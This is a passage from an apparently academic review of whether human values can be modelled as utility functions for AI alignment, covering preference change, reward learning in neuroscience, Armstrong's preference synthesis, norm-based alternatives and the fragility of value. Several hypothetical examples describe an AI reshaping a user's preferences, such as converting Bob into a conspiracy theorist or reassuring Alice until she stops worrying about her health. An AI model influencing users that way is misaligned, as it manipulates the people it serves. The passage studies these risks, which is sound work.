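Under initial reward, the machine leaves Bob alone if he starts out normal. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him that way, pulling him back if he begins to recover. It also pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there. ParetoUD requires that no version of the person rate the result below what would have happened had the machine done nothing. That rules out converting Bob, but also anything else that even one possible Bob would rate worse than inaction.

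Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious, and that there may be no straightforward solution. Eight objectives and a few toy examples don't prove that no better objective exists. Independently of the list, Carroll and colleagues also argue that if the same numbers described a man who hates exercise until he takes it up, most people would welcome the influence. The formal structure is the same in both cases, so it can't be what makes the influence on Bob objectionable.

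*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) accepts that machines will influence people and considers how to govern that influence. It divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Its model represents a person's beliefs separately from their preferences, and what the machine does separately from how its designers arrange the interaction. The machine tries to improve the person's true well-being over the whole period, subject to limits on how it may change the person. The paper offers a sketch without experiments, and much of the difficulty lies in "true well-being", which the model takes as given but the machine has to estimate.

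### Dating the utilities, or adding preferences about preferences

A defender of utility functions could say that none of this is a real obstacle, because the function can take the date or the person's state of mind as an input. Bob's utility for conspiracy theories would then be −100 when he is normal and +100 when he isn't. This is a fair description of Bob, and it removes the contradiction, as putting the past into the state did for promises.

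Making θ part of the state, though, doesn't determine which objective a machine should pursue. The most natural single reward function would then score each event by the θ the person has at that moment. This is real-time reward, the objective that converts Bob. But a designer can also write the other objectives as functions of Bob's history, so the notation is compatible with all of them. Carroll and colleagues make the same point.

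The other reply is that people have preferences about their preferences, and that these can determine which self's preferences count. Bob doesn't currently want to become someone who wants conspiracy theories. Kanwal and Tran build this idea into their model as limits called meta-preferences. One, inner coherence, limits how far a person's layers of preference may conflict over time. Another, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person may be with the whole course of events, judged by their final preferences.

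Neither of these two limits would protect Bob. Once he is a committed conspiracy theorist, his wants, goals, identity and values might agree perfectly, and he would look back on his conversion with approval. Kanwal and Tran also require that influence be free of manipulation and that people's beliefs be well grounded, so Bob's protection would have to come from these requirements. They are sensible standards for how preferences may form, but they don't come from Bob's preferences.

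Preferences about preferences are more useful when they stay the same while the preferences they concern change. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore this and order fast food. If she still wishes she didn't want the fast food, her wish agrees with her original instruction, and the assistant has a reason to refuse the order. But she may have stopped worrying about her health altogether, perhaps because the assistant had been reassuring her. Her preference about her preferences would then have changed too, and the assistant would have to decide whether to follow the old one or the new one.

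## Valuation that does not consult a model of the world

Martin posts a card to Dana's last known address every December out of habit, so the premise that valuing is model-based fails in this case. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tried to find out how much behaviour relies on a world model and what produces the rest.

### Three ways to value an action

Luke Muehlhauser's *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012) draws on a chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan to describe three systems that may contribute to a choice.

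Model-based valuation predicts the possible outcomes of an action and values the action at its expected utility. If an outcome becomes less likely or less attractive, the action's value changes at once. The drawback is the amount of computation, which grows quickly when each action leads to further choices.

Model-free valuation keeps a single number V for each action and corrects it after each experience:

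V ← V + α(r − V).

Here r is the reward that followed the action, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference r − V is the reward prediction error. Suppose a rat starts with V = 0 for pressing a lever, each press earns a reward of 1, and α is 0.1. The first press raises V to 0.1 and the second to 0.19. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool et al., 2016) uses a longer version of the rule that also passes value back to earlier actions in a sequence. In both versions, V contains no information about what the reward was.

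Pavlovian valuation consists of built-in tendencies to approach some things and withdraw from others. In a 1986 experiment by Wayne Hershberger, chicks kept running towards a food bowl that moved away when they approached and came closer when they retreated. Young children can behave similarly. Sotala describes a test in which a child points to one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats, even though they understand that they will get the tray with two.

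### A lever with worthless food

Psychologists distinguish the first two kinds of valuation with a devaluation test. Suppose a rat has a stored value of 0.8 for pressing a lever that delivers food. An experimenter then makes the food worthless to the rat, for example by pairing it with illness away from the lever. The rat's best alternative is worth 0.3, its learning rate is 0.1, and it always chooses the action with the higher value.

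A rat that uses a model predicts that the lever will deliver the food, values the food at 0 and stops pressing immediately. A model-free rat has only the 0.8. Each further press brings a reward of 0, so after n presses the stored value is

0.8 × 0.9ⁿ.

After nine presses the value is 0.310, still above 0.3, so the rat presses a tenth time. The value then drops to 0.279, and the rat stops.

No fixed utility for the food explains these presses, because it would have to be above 0.3 for the first ten and below 0.3 afterwards, although the food hasn't changed. A constant utility for pressing itself doesn't explain why the rat stops. A utility function over histories can fit the presses by assigning the highest utility to exactly ten, but a function of this kind can fit any behavior.

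The observer could also attribute the presses to the rat's beliefs. Perhaps the rat values the spoiled food at 0 but thinks the lever may deliver some other food worth 1, with a probability that starts at 0.8 and falls each time that food doesn't come. This explanation fits the presses just as well, but it assumes the rat has a belief about a second food when a single stored number would explain them too.

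Real rats show both patterns. In experiments that Christopher Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less after the food had made them ill. Rats that had earned it with 500 presses kept pressing about as much as before. The lever delivered no food during the test, so the rats couldn't learn from tasting it again.

Abel and Ho explain that researchers treat this as a test for goals because a goal combines with new knowledge. If someone moves the water in a maze and a rat stops going to the old place, this suggests that the rat was looking for water. A rat acting out of habit would keep going to the old place.

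Long training has been much less effective at producing habits in people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training failed to make people less sensitive to devaluation. Habits do appear under more specific conditions. David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers popcorn that was either fresh or a week old. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, although they didn't like it. When they had to eat with their non-dominant hand, they ate less of the stale popcorn.

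The popcorn experiment suggests that a human habit can depend on a particular place and even a particular movement. The failed experiments show that repetition alone does not reliably create a habit, but they don't show that people have few habits, because a laboratory task that changes the place or movement may miss them.

### Planning in the two-step task

Most of the evidence on people comes from a different test. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues had 17 people each play 201 trials of a two-step game. A participant first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own usual screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30%. On that second screen, the participant chose between two options, each with its own chance of paying out. These chances drifted slowly, so there was always something to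 learn.

Suppose a participant picks symbol A, which usually leads to the pink screen, but this time she lands on the blue screen and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A was followed by a reward. A planner switches to B, which is more likely to lead back to blue. Suppose the win raises her estimate of the blue screen's value from 0.5 to 0.6, while pink stays at 0.5. Then B is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57, and A is worth 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.53.

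People used both methods. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether they had reached the second screen by the common or the rare route. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two, the median weights were 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based ones. The mixture varied between people, and only seven of the 17 showed both effects individually.

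The researchers also scanned participants' brains and found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region neuroscientists associate with reward prediction errors, reflected both model-free and model-based values, in proportions similar to those in each person's choices. They had expected it to reflect only model-free values. The result cast doubt on the idea of two separate systems. Later imaging research found flaws in analyses of this kind and, with better methods, found no model-free prediction errors in the region.

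The behavioural result became harder to interpret when *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) suggested that people might be planning with a mistaken model. Feher da Silva and Hare simulated agents that only planned, but wrongly believed that one of the first symbols was unlucky and would halve the value of whatever came next. The standard analysis classified these agents as partly model-free.

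They then gave 45 people the task with a story that explained the rare transitions. In one version, participants played musicians who travelled by magic carpet to perform for genies. The median weight on planning was 0.76 in one group and 0.79 in the other, compared with 0.39 in the original study and 0.27 among the 206 people tested by Kool and colleagues. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, a short account of the 2020 study, reports that the team had expected the story to reduce confusion, but not to remove all evidence of model-free learning.

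A preregistered repeat of the magic-carpet version with 59 students again found a mixture, even after excluding students who misunderstood the instructions. In another group, the options stayed in the same positions on the screen, so each choice always required the same movement. Winning had a stronger effect on whether people repeated a choice in this group, though the fitted weights hardly differed between the groups. This agrees with the popcorn experiment, where changing hands weakened the habit.

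The opposite error is also possible. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) show in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* that in some variants of the task, learners with no model produce the pattern that researchers usually take as evidence of planning.

The finding that people plan has held up well, but the 61% is not a reliable estimate of how much human choice is model-free, because the proportion depends so much on how people understand the game.

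### Habits without stored values

Even when people don't plan, they may not be using stored values. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) reanalysed seven data sets with 594 people in total. In most of the data sets, people learned by trial and error which of three actions was correct for each of two to six pictures.

Someone who updates stored values should avoid an action more each time it fails. Collins found that people did this when they had few pictures to remember. With six pictures, they seemed not to learn from their earlier mistakes at all in most of the data sets. In two data sets, their late errors were more often repeats of earlier ones.

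The model that fitted best combines working memory with a slow habit process. Working memory keeps track of what was right and wrong but can't hold much. The habit process strengthens the link between a picture and an action each time the person responds to the picture with that action, whether or not it was correct. If the link's strength is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, a mistake would lower the strength to 0.45 under the model-free rule, but the habit process raises it to 0.55.

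By itself, the habit process would only repeat whatever the person happened to do. But working memory leads the person to choose correct actions more often, and the habit process then strengthens those actions. The resulting behavior can look just like that of someone learning values from rewards. If Collins is right, an algorithm that infers values from such habits will find numbers that correspond to nothing in the habit process, which records only how often the person has taken each action.

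Collins's tasks involved simple associations, so the result may not extend to all habits. But Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) also cast doubt on the standard rule. They used neural networks to search for the best description of each part of the learning process, and found that successful models needed flexible memories of past events, not just a single reward prediction that is gradually updated.

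One method between planning and storing a single value is to store predictions about which situations usually follow an action and combine them with current rewards. A person who did this would adapt quickly when a reward changed but slowly when the order of events changed, and two experiments found this pattern in people. Many researchers still use the original two-way division. For example, *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can learn when to use each kind of control.

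### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that reward has at least two parts, wanting and liking, which depend on different processes in the brain. Wanting is close to appetite or craving, and liking to how good something tastes. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions will starve unless someone feeds them, yet they still lick their lips when they taste sugar. Addiction may be the opposite case, in which someone craves a drug without enjoying it much.

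Choices mainly reveal wanting. If an addict takes a drug every day, revealed preference assigns it a high utility, even though he may neither enjoy it nor approve of taking it.

Wanting can also change without new experience. Rats normally dislike very salty water and avoid it. Sotala reports that rats deprived of salt start to want it before they have tasted it in that state and learned that they now like it. The model-free rule can't produce this, because V changes only after a reward arrives. Something in the rat must connect the cue with salt and salt with its current need, so even a fairly basic motivation can involve some information about outcomes.

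### Whether the brain has a common scale

A psychological representation needs something in the brain that corresponds to the utility function. If the brain puts apples, money and free time on one scale before choosing among them, that would be some evidence that such a thing exists.

Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued in 2012 that the brain represents the value of different kinds of reward on a common scale. They combined 13 brain-imaging studies and found that activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, rose with the value people placed on several kinds of reward. Other studies have found that activity there also reflects risk, delay and effort, as expected if the signal combines an option's costs and benefits.

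Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv accepted in a 2021 paper that brain activity correlates with value, but they gave reasons to doubt that the brain computes value on a common scale by default.

Researchers infer an option's value from a person's choices and then look for brain activity that varies with it. But a highly valued option also attracts attention and makes a person more ready to act, so the activity may reflect attention or readiness to act rather than value.

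Hayden and Niv also argue that people can choose without values. Someone looking for a flat might take the cheapest and consider the commute only if two rents are close. They would have to compare rents and commutes, but they wouldn't need a number for how good each flat is. A brain could also learn directly which actions to take, strengthening or weakening its tendencies without recording how good each action was. Collins's habit process is even simpler, since it doesn't use outcomes at all.

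The strongest evidence on the other side comes from stimulating the brain directly. In monkey experiments published in 2020, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, while the monkeys considered different juices. Weak currents shifted their choices roughly as though the value of the juice on offer had gone up. This is hard to explain if activity in this region is only a by-product of choosing.

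The dispute isn't settled, and both sides could be partly right. A monkey that chooses between two juices hundreds of times a day has good reason to put them on one scale, but a person choosing between a legal and a musical career may have no reason to do so. Neurons that seem to encode value adjust their firing to the range of values on offer, so the same firing rate can stand for a small amount of juice in one session and a large amount in another. A scale like this could guide every choice within a session without being a lasting utility function. It might resemble the simplified models that people build for particular tasks.

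### Theories of human values based on learning

Several accounts of human values start from reward learning. Sotala treats values as concepts that carry the brain's value function, and suggests that a concept comes to group situations in which a person has received rewards, which the person then values for their own sake. Feelings about one concept spread to others, much as a learning algorithm passes value back to the states that lead to a reward. For example, someone afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest one.

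This account plausibly explains how a utility function over an abstract world model could arise, with concepts from the model and numbers from reward. Sotala accepts that the result need not be a consistent ordering. He also admits that his framework isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires.

Sotala's account, which he presents as a preliminary conjecture, gives priority to liking over wanting because he thinks wanting something without liking it is closer to a compulsion. This works well for the addict but less well for Martin's wish that Dana be happy. If the good feeling belongs to the concept "Dana is happy", a machine should try to make her happy. But Sotala also suggests that a machine unsure about a scenario could estimate how much reward the person would get from living in it. Like a reward function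 over Martin's experience, that estimate would be the same whether Dana was happy or miserable.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, replaces the single value function with many "shards", each of which influences decisions in certain contexts. Shards form over time as rewards strengthen whatever thoughts and actions came before them. A toddler who has enjoyed juice develops a shard that is active when juice is nearby and makes the toddler more likely to choose plans that lead to it. Later shards might concern friends or honesty. On this view, Martin's loyalty to Dana and his taste for curry are separate influences that compete when a situation activates both, and there may be no fixed rate at which he would trade one for the other.

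The theory assumes that the genome hard-codes only crude reward circuits. Pope and Turner argue that genes can't directly make someone afraid of death, because each brain learns its own concept of death and stores it in an unpredictable place. Geoffrey Miller replies that their argument would rule out far too much. He argues that genes can build a spine without having to find a finished one, and that natural selection keeps whichever variants work.

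Miller's main evidence is heritability, the share of variation between people that is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 49%, while growing up in the same family usually made little difference. Miller reports heritability of about 40% for political values and some heritability for moral and religious values.

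These figures are a problem for the view that values come mostly from upbringing, but less so for the view that people learn values from rewards, because genes can affect how rewarding each thing is. If Ada's genes make her enjoy company more than Bea does, Ada may come to value friendship more, and that difference will be heritable even though she learned to value friendship. As Miller acknowledges, heritability studies explain differences between people, not how a trait develops.

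Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for its relevance to AI safety, proposes that a large part of the brain learns a world model from scratch, while older regions such as the brainstem contain built-in reactions to things like pain and sweetness. The part that learns also comes to predict these reactions from a person's thoughts. This gives concepts in the world model a positive or negative value, and a thought's value comes largely from the concepts it contains. If Martin has warm associations with Dana, a plan that involves her will seem more attractive to him.

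This comes closer than shard theory to a function over an abstract world model, but its input is a thought rather than a state of the world. "Helping Dana leave her job" and "Dana losing her income" can describe the same event but have different values because they contain different concepts. Martin could have a definite value for each thought and still have no single value for the event. We would expect wording to affect people's answers if they valued things this way, and it does.

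### The reply that mechanism doesn't matter

A defender of as-if representations can accept all of this, because such a representation only has to match a person's choices, whether the brain makes them by planning, using stored values or repeating past actions.

The reply works as long as circumstances stay the same. Suppose Martin has bought the same coffee every week for ten years. A function that assigns utility to its taste and one that assigns utility to buying that brand fit his purchases equally well. Then the manufacturer changes the recipe, and Martin dislikes the new taste but keeps buying the coffee without thinking for another month. The taste-based function wrongly predicts that he will stop as soon as he dislikes it. The brand-based function predicts his purchases correctly for that month, then fails when he stops.

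An observer can fix either function by adding the strength of Martin's habit as a variable. The new function may predict his purchases well, but a machine that used it as a specification would order coffee he dislikes because the function gives buying it a high score. The mechanism therefore matters for predicting what Martin will do after a change, and it matters more for writing a specification.

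### The reply that habits are not values

Defenders can instead say that Martin's habits aren't part of what he values and so don't belong in his utility function. Muehlhauser suggests that people might, on reflection, endorse the model-based system and reject the other two as crude approximations. Those two systems could then be causing the inconsistencies in human choice and obscuring an underlying utility function. He adds that nobody knows whether the model-based system uses anything like a coherent utility function.

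This is plainly right for the coffee but risky as a general rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI alignment, warned that it sounded suspiciously convenient, and imagined someone discovering afterwards that love and friendship had been in the other two systems. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay asked where the model-based system gets its ultimate goals. Another, relying on Byrnes's picture, answered that the original source of value is the built-in, Pavlovian part. A planner needs utilities for outcomes, and if those come from reactions to pain, sweetness or a friendly face, discarding the reactions may leave the planner without goals.

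Whether a valuation uses a world model is also a poor guide to whether the person endorses it. When his niece Ada falls over and cries, Martin picks her up before predicting anything, and he would be horrified if a machine dismissed this as a reflex. Planning can serve desires he rejects, just as an addict may plan carefully to get a drug. If envy led Martin to work out how to spoil Dana's career, his plan would be entirely model-based.

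A better approach is to put the devaluation test to Martin as a question. Suppose he learned that Dana had left the old address years ago and the new tenant threw his cards away. If he would then rather not send one, he values Dana hearing from him, and the habit had outlived that purpose. But he might say that writing her name once a year is how he stays her friend, whether or not she ever knows. Sending the card would then belong in his utility function, even though he does it without thinking.

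## Building a utility function out of inconsistent values, or doing without one

We learn about only one of Martin's habits by asking whether he would still send the card if nobody read it. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed gathering a huge number of such judgments from one person and combining them into a utility function. He accepts that people's preferences change, contradict each other and have many gaps. He still wants a utility function because he expects a self-modifying machine to preserve it more reliably than a looser set of preferences, and because designers can easily move it from one system to another.

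### Armstrong's method

The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes Armstrong's method, in which the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences. People supply the assumptions, the definitions and the rule for combining the results.

1. Find the person's partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, within the person's own mental model, such as "I wish I were rich rather than poor". Each has a weight for how strongly the person feels it.
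2. Elicit them with short hypothetical questions. A long conversation could create preferences that weren't there before.
3. Work out what "rich" or "friend" refers to, by finding what in the world the person's internal variables predict.
4. Use machine learning to group similar preferences and extend them to situations the person has never considered. A fear of being mugged might become a general dislike of violence and theft.
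5. Adjust the weights using meta-preferences, which are preferences about preferences. If Martin wishes he were less envious, his envy counts for less.
6. Add up the weighted preferences. Meta-preferences about the method itself can change how this works.
7. Check the result for disasters.

In the first step, Armstrong gets around the theorem he proved with Mindermann by looking at a person's mental models instead of their behaviour. He admits that treating these models as the source of the person's preferences is itself a normative assumption.

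The method can correct some mistakes. If a man wants to date a woman only because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the utility function should contain happiness and respect rather than dating her. A machine that correctly predicted that dating her wouldn't make him happy and respected would then steer him away from it.

One commenter objected that people often have no mental model until somebody asks. He said that when he is offered tea or coffee, he makes one up on the spot, and that it depends on the wording of the question. Armstrong answered that the person still has tastes and meta-preferences that bear on the choice. Another commenter said that he valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and doubted that standard machine learning could tell either. Armstrong assigned this problem to the third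 step, which therefore has to solve much of what Wentworth called the pointers problem. Armstrong gave the whole approach a 10% chance of working, or a little more, but was 95% confident that some of the ideas would help other methods.

### Two rules for combining the same preferences

Suppose Martin is deciding whether to move to his brother's town. A machine asks him about each consideration several times in different words, and his answers vary.

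| Partial preference | Favours | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living near his brother | Moving | 6 | 3 |
| Keeping his garden | Staying | 3 | 0.5 |
| Keeping his chess club | Staying | 2 | 0.5 |

If the machine adds up the averages, moving gets 6 and staying gets 3 + 2 = 5, so he should move. But it could first subtract each weight's standard deviation from its average, so that uncertain preferences count for less. Moving then gets 3 and staying gets 2.5 + 1.5 = 4, so he should stay.

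Both rules come from *Full toy model for preference learning*, in which Armstrong applies his method to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes. The second rule is one of the robot's meta-preferences, and the final utility function is a weighted mixture of the two rules' results. Suppose Martin has the same meta-preference, with a weight of 1, and the default rule has a weight of d. Moving scores 1 higher than staying under the default rule and 1 lower under the second rule, so he should move if d is above 1 and stay if it is below. The designer chooses d, which isn't one of Martin's preferences.

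The robot also has gaps in its preferences. It prefers an egg to be further left on the conveyor belt, but it has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg anywhere else. The method fills this gap by giving the two categories the same average value. As a result, some places on the belt get a positive value, although common sense suggests none should. A similar convention would fill any gap in Martin's preferences.

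In another version, a second robot sorts objects in the same room. When asked beforehand, the first robot says it cares equally about what each of them achieves, so its utility is the sum of their scores. When asked halfway through, it says it mainly wants not to fall behind, so its utility is closer to the smaller score. The sum ranks scores of 3 and 9 above 5 and 5, but the minimum reverses that order. Armstrong uses the robot's meta-preferences to decide which answer to trust, but if it has none, the method needs another default.

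Armstrong hopes that such details don't matter much, as long as every version avoids disaster. That's reasonable if Martin strongly prefers to avoid the disasters, since every sensible rule would respect that preference, but it doesn't help him decide whether to move.

### What a better-informed person would want

Armstrong starts from what someone prefers at a particular time. In 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed a more idealised target, coherent extrapolated volition. A machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky meant this for humanity as a whole, but one can also ask what Martin alone would want under those conditions.

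A common objection is that idealisation has no unique end point. Suppose Martin wonders whether he still has to keep his late aunt's piano. One argument is that nobody can wrong a person who no longer exists. Another is that people's interests outlive them, which is why we respect wills. Martin may accept whichever argument he hears first and later dismiss the other as sentimental or as a clever trick. Either way, he knows both arguments and is content with his conclusion, so more information wouldn't settle which conclusion to follow.

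The machine could act only on conclusions that he would reach by every reasonable route. That would often leave it with a set of utility functions, like the one for Dana's career, and somebody would have to decide which routes were reasonable. *Full-Stack Alignment* similarly argues that deciding what counts as "full information" requires judgments from outside the person's preferences.

Yudkowsky wanted people's idealised wishes to govern the idealisation too. But a comment on *a theory of human values* argues that designers must at some point hand control to a reflection procedure they specified in advance. Nobody knows how often real people's reflection would split as Martin's does here, so the objection shows only that a unique answer isn't guaranteed.

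### Norms for a role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would change the target. They object to each of the four theses that they call preferentist and suggest an alternative.

| Thesis | Objection | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People approximately maximise a utility function | They make systematic errors, and they construct preferences from reasons and values | Model their limited thinking, and learn the concepts they use to evaluate things |
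| Rationality means maximising expected utility | Rational agents needn't do this, and the theory leaves open which preferences are acceptable | Build systems whose preferences are coherent only locally, or which reason about preferences |
| Alignment with one person means satisfying that person's preferences | This assumes preferences that are fixed, complete and independent of context and other people | Use the norms of a task or role, such as the ideal of a good assistant |
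| Alignment with many people means satisfying their aggregate preferences | The aggregate may not track welfare or what is acceptable | Use standards that the people affected agree on, with different ones for different systems |

For example, Martin might use one machine to plan holidays and another to do his taxes. The holiday planner could learn a reward function, because he is happy to trade comfort against price. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks like this. The tax machine should follow the norms of accountancy, so it would not hide his income even if he wanted it to. It also wouldn't need information about how he weighs Dana's happiness against his brother's health.

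This seems an advantage for specialised systems. It helps less with a general assistant, because a good assistant has to find out what the person wants. The ideal of a good assistant might include asking before doing anything irreversible, but when Martin's envy and his goodwill conflict, the machine still has to judge which one he would want it to act on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that their paper covers many topics briefly and aims to set a research agenda, not to prove any one thesis.

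Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also reject preferences as the target, but they worry that people with bad values could negotiate bad norms. They instead propose a fixed minimum standard, under which a system should pursue competence but never sacrifice accuracy, honesty or lawfulness for better results. They want honesty to be a constraint because a system that pursued only good outcomes would learn to tell useful lies, such as exaggerating a treatment's prospects so that patients keep taking it.

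These constraints limit how a machine may help Martin but don't specify what it should help him with. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines how to measure competence, so their proposal still needs some account of what the user wants.

### Thick models of value

In philosophy, a "thick" concept both describes and evaluates. Calling a nurse cruel describes how she behaves and condemns her, whereas calling her bad only condemns her. *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes "thick models of value", which would represent what people care about along with some of its structure and reasons.

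The paper criticises two existing ways of representing values, as preferences and as written principles. Preferences mix values with addictions, fads and social pressure. If someone puts her career before her friends, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or afraid of disappointing her parents. Written principles keep more meaning but can be interpreted in too many ways. If a student asks a machine instructed to "be helpful" for the answers to a take-home exam, it could reasonably give them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without the answers.

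The paper describes four ways to add structure, which designers can combine.

- Restrict what counts as a value, for example to things that are part of living well and not just a means to something else. Wealth would usually fail this test.
- Require a connection with practice. A rule counts as a norm only if a community really accepts it or uses it to cooperate.
- Test the value or norm for basic fitness. Honesty tends to be useful to many people in many situations, which a passing fashion does not.
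- Require an improvement on an earlier value. Someone torn between honesty and tact might adopt respect for the listener, which helps explain when each should come first.

In a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, such as whether it is kind or supportive. Asking for preferences might only split people between two recommendations, and asking for principles might produce slogans. An assistant could also model one person's values this way. If Martin asked for help with his health, it might learn that he wanted energy and enjoyment rather than the longest possible life.

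Thick models would help with the three people who refuse cheese for different reasons, because they record the reasons. They would also make it easier to tell a considered change of mind from the effects of manipulation. But they may be compatible with utility functions. In the formula f(x) = U(L₁(x), …, Lₙ(x)), one of the attributes could be whether the staff treat a patient with dignity. A thick model would describe the attributes better, but U would still be needed to resolve conflicts between them.

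Restricting what counts as a value also has a drawback. Martin's liking for curry might fail every test for what counts as a value, but he would still want a machine that cooks for him to take it into account. *Full-Stack Alignment* acknowledges that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

### What alignment papers assume

Smart and colleagues examined how much the research literature relies on the approach these critics reject. They started with four highly cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing and kept 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

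The review found that 79% of the papers (about 74) neither defined nor described what they meant by values. It also found that 82% used preferences in place of values and 90% treated values as measurable.

The share that relied on utility maximisation, 87%, was likely to be high because the sample consisted of papers that cite the founding works on training from human feedback. As Smart and colleagues point out, such training usually involves fitting a reward function and then maximising it. Work on other approaches to alignment may differ. The two readers also often disagreed. They gave the same answer on whether a paper defined values 75% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22. On utility maximisation, they agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.37.

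Smart and colleagues also argue that anyone who trains models this way is committed to believing that values are individual, static and reducible to one dimension. This goes too far, because an engineer can use a reward function as a training tool without believing that it describes anyone's values, just as an economist can use an as-if representation. The finding about definitions is more damaging, because a researcher who hasn't said what values are can't check whether the reward function captures them.

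### Whether choosing requires a ranking

Defenders of utility functions can reply that every alternative contains an implicit one. A machine always does something, even if it only waits. When two norms or values conflict, it acts on one of them, so its choices must reflect some ranking. It would be better to write the ranking down so that people can inspect it.

It is a mistake to infer that anything able to choose between options must also rank them. Suppose a machine plans Martin's Saturdays by comparing two options at a time and picking the one that does better on more of his three concerns.

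| Concern | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Overtime | Visiting his brother | Fishing |
| Duty | Visiting his brother | Fishing | Overtime |
| Pleasure | Fishing | Overtime | Visiting his brother |

Overtime beats the visit on money and pleasure, the visit beats fishing on money and duty, and fishing beats overtime on duty and pleasure. The machine can always choose, but no ranking of the three options fits its choices. If it compares overtime with the visit first and then compares the winner with fishing, Martin goes fishing. If it starts with the visit and fishing, he works overtime. In a discussion of whether people have a single ultimate value, one commenter compared the mind to a government, whose decisions depend on parliamentary procedure and tradition, without any common measure of value.

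We could still represent the machine's behaviour by a utility function over complete histories, but such a function exists for any behaviour. The defender's better argument is that a machine that chose like this and kept no record of its earlier choices would be open to a money pump, and that Martin might reasonably dislike having his weekends depend on the order in which the machine compares the options. These problems are a reason to want the machine to be more consistent, but they aren't evidence that Martin has a ranking for it to discover.

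The defender is also right that hidden trade-offs are hard to criticise. If a machine must enrol Dana in a course before a deadline and can't reach her, it may pick law or toss a coin. Either way, its designers should be able to explain the choice. They can record that her values didn't settle the question, without inventing a number for how much security is worth to her.

### How good an approximation has to be

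Someone who builds a utility function will get parts of it wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* studies how bad the results can be. It supposes that designers can guarantee that a machine's value function, g, resembles the human one in some specified way. The machine then optimises the world for g. As the machine's power grows without limit, it becomes almost certain to reach a state where g is close to its maximum. The paper calls g catastrophic if this always drives expected human value to its lowest possible level.

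The simplest version has finitely many states, f and g assign each state a value from 0 to 1, and the designers can guarantee only that f and g differ on at most a fraction β of the states. In the paper's example, a machine controls two railway switches.

| Result | Human value | Machine's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
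| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The machine's values are correct for three of the four states, but it still causes the crash. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* proves that if people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic function can pass the designers' test whenever β allows at least one error. In a continuous version, however strict the test is, some catastrophic function passes it. The proof adds a narrow spike to the human function at the worst state, so the two functions differ only in a small region around that state.

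A limit on g's error in every state would therefore be a much better guarantee than average accuracy. If g were never wrong by more than ε, the state the machine chose could be worse than the best one by at most 2ε, because g could be too high by ε for the chosen state and too low by ε for the best one. With values from 0 to 1 and errors of at most 0.05, the loss could not exceed 0.1. But the designers would have to know that the limit held for every state.

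In the third version, the machine and people share the attributes in f(x) = U(L₁(x), …, Lₙ(x)), but the machine may weigh them differently. The paper assumes that attribute values are bounded. One of its examples is a restaurant where the attributes are the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Suppose the restaurant has four plans, its owner gives satisfaction double weight, and the machine gives meals double weight.

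| Plan | Meals | Satisfaction | Owner's value | Machine's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap food | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Decent food | 60 | 60 | 180 | 180 |
| Luxury food | 0 | 80 | 160 | 80 |
| Close | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

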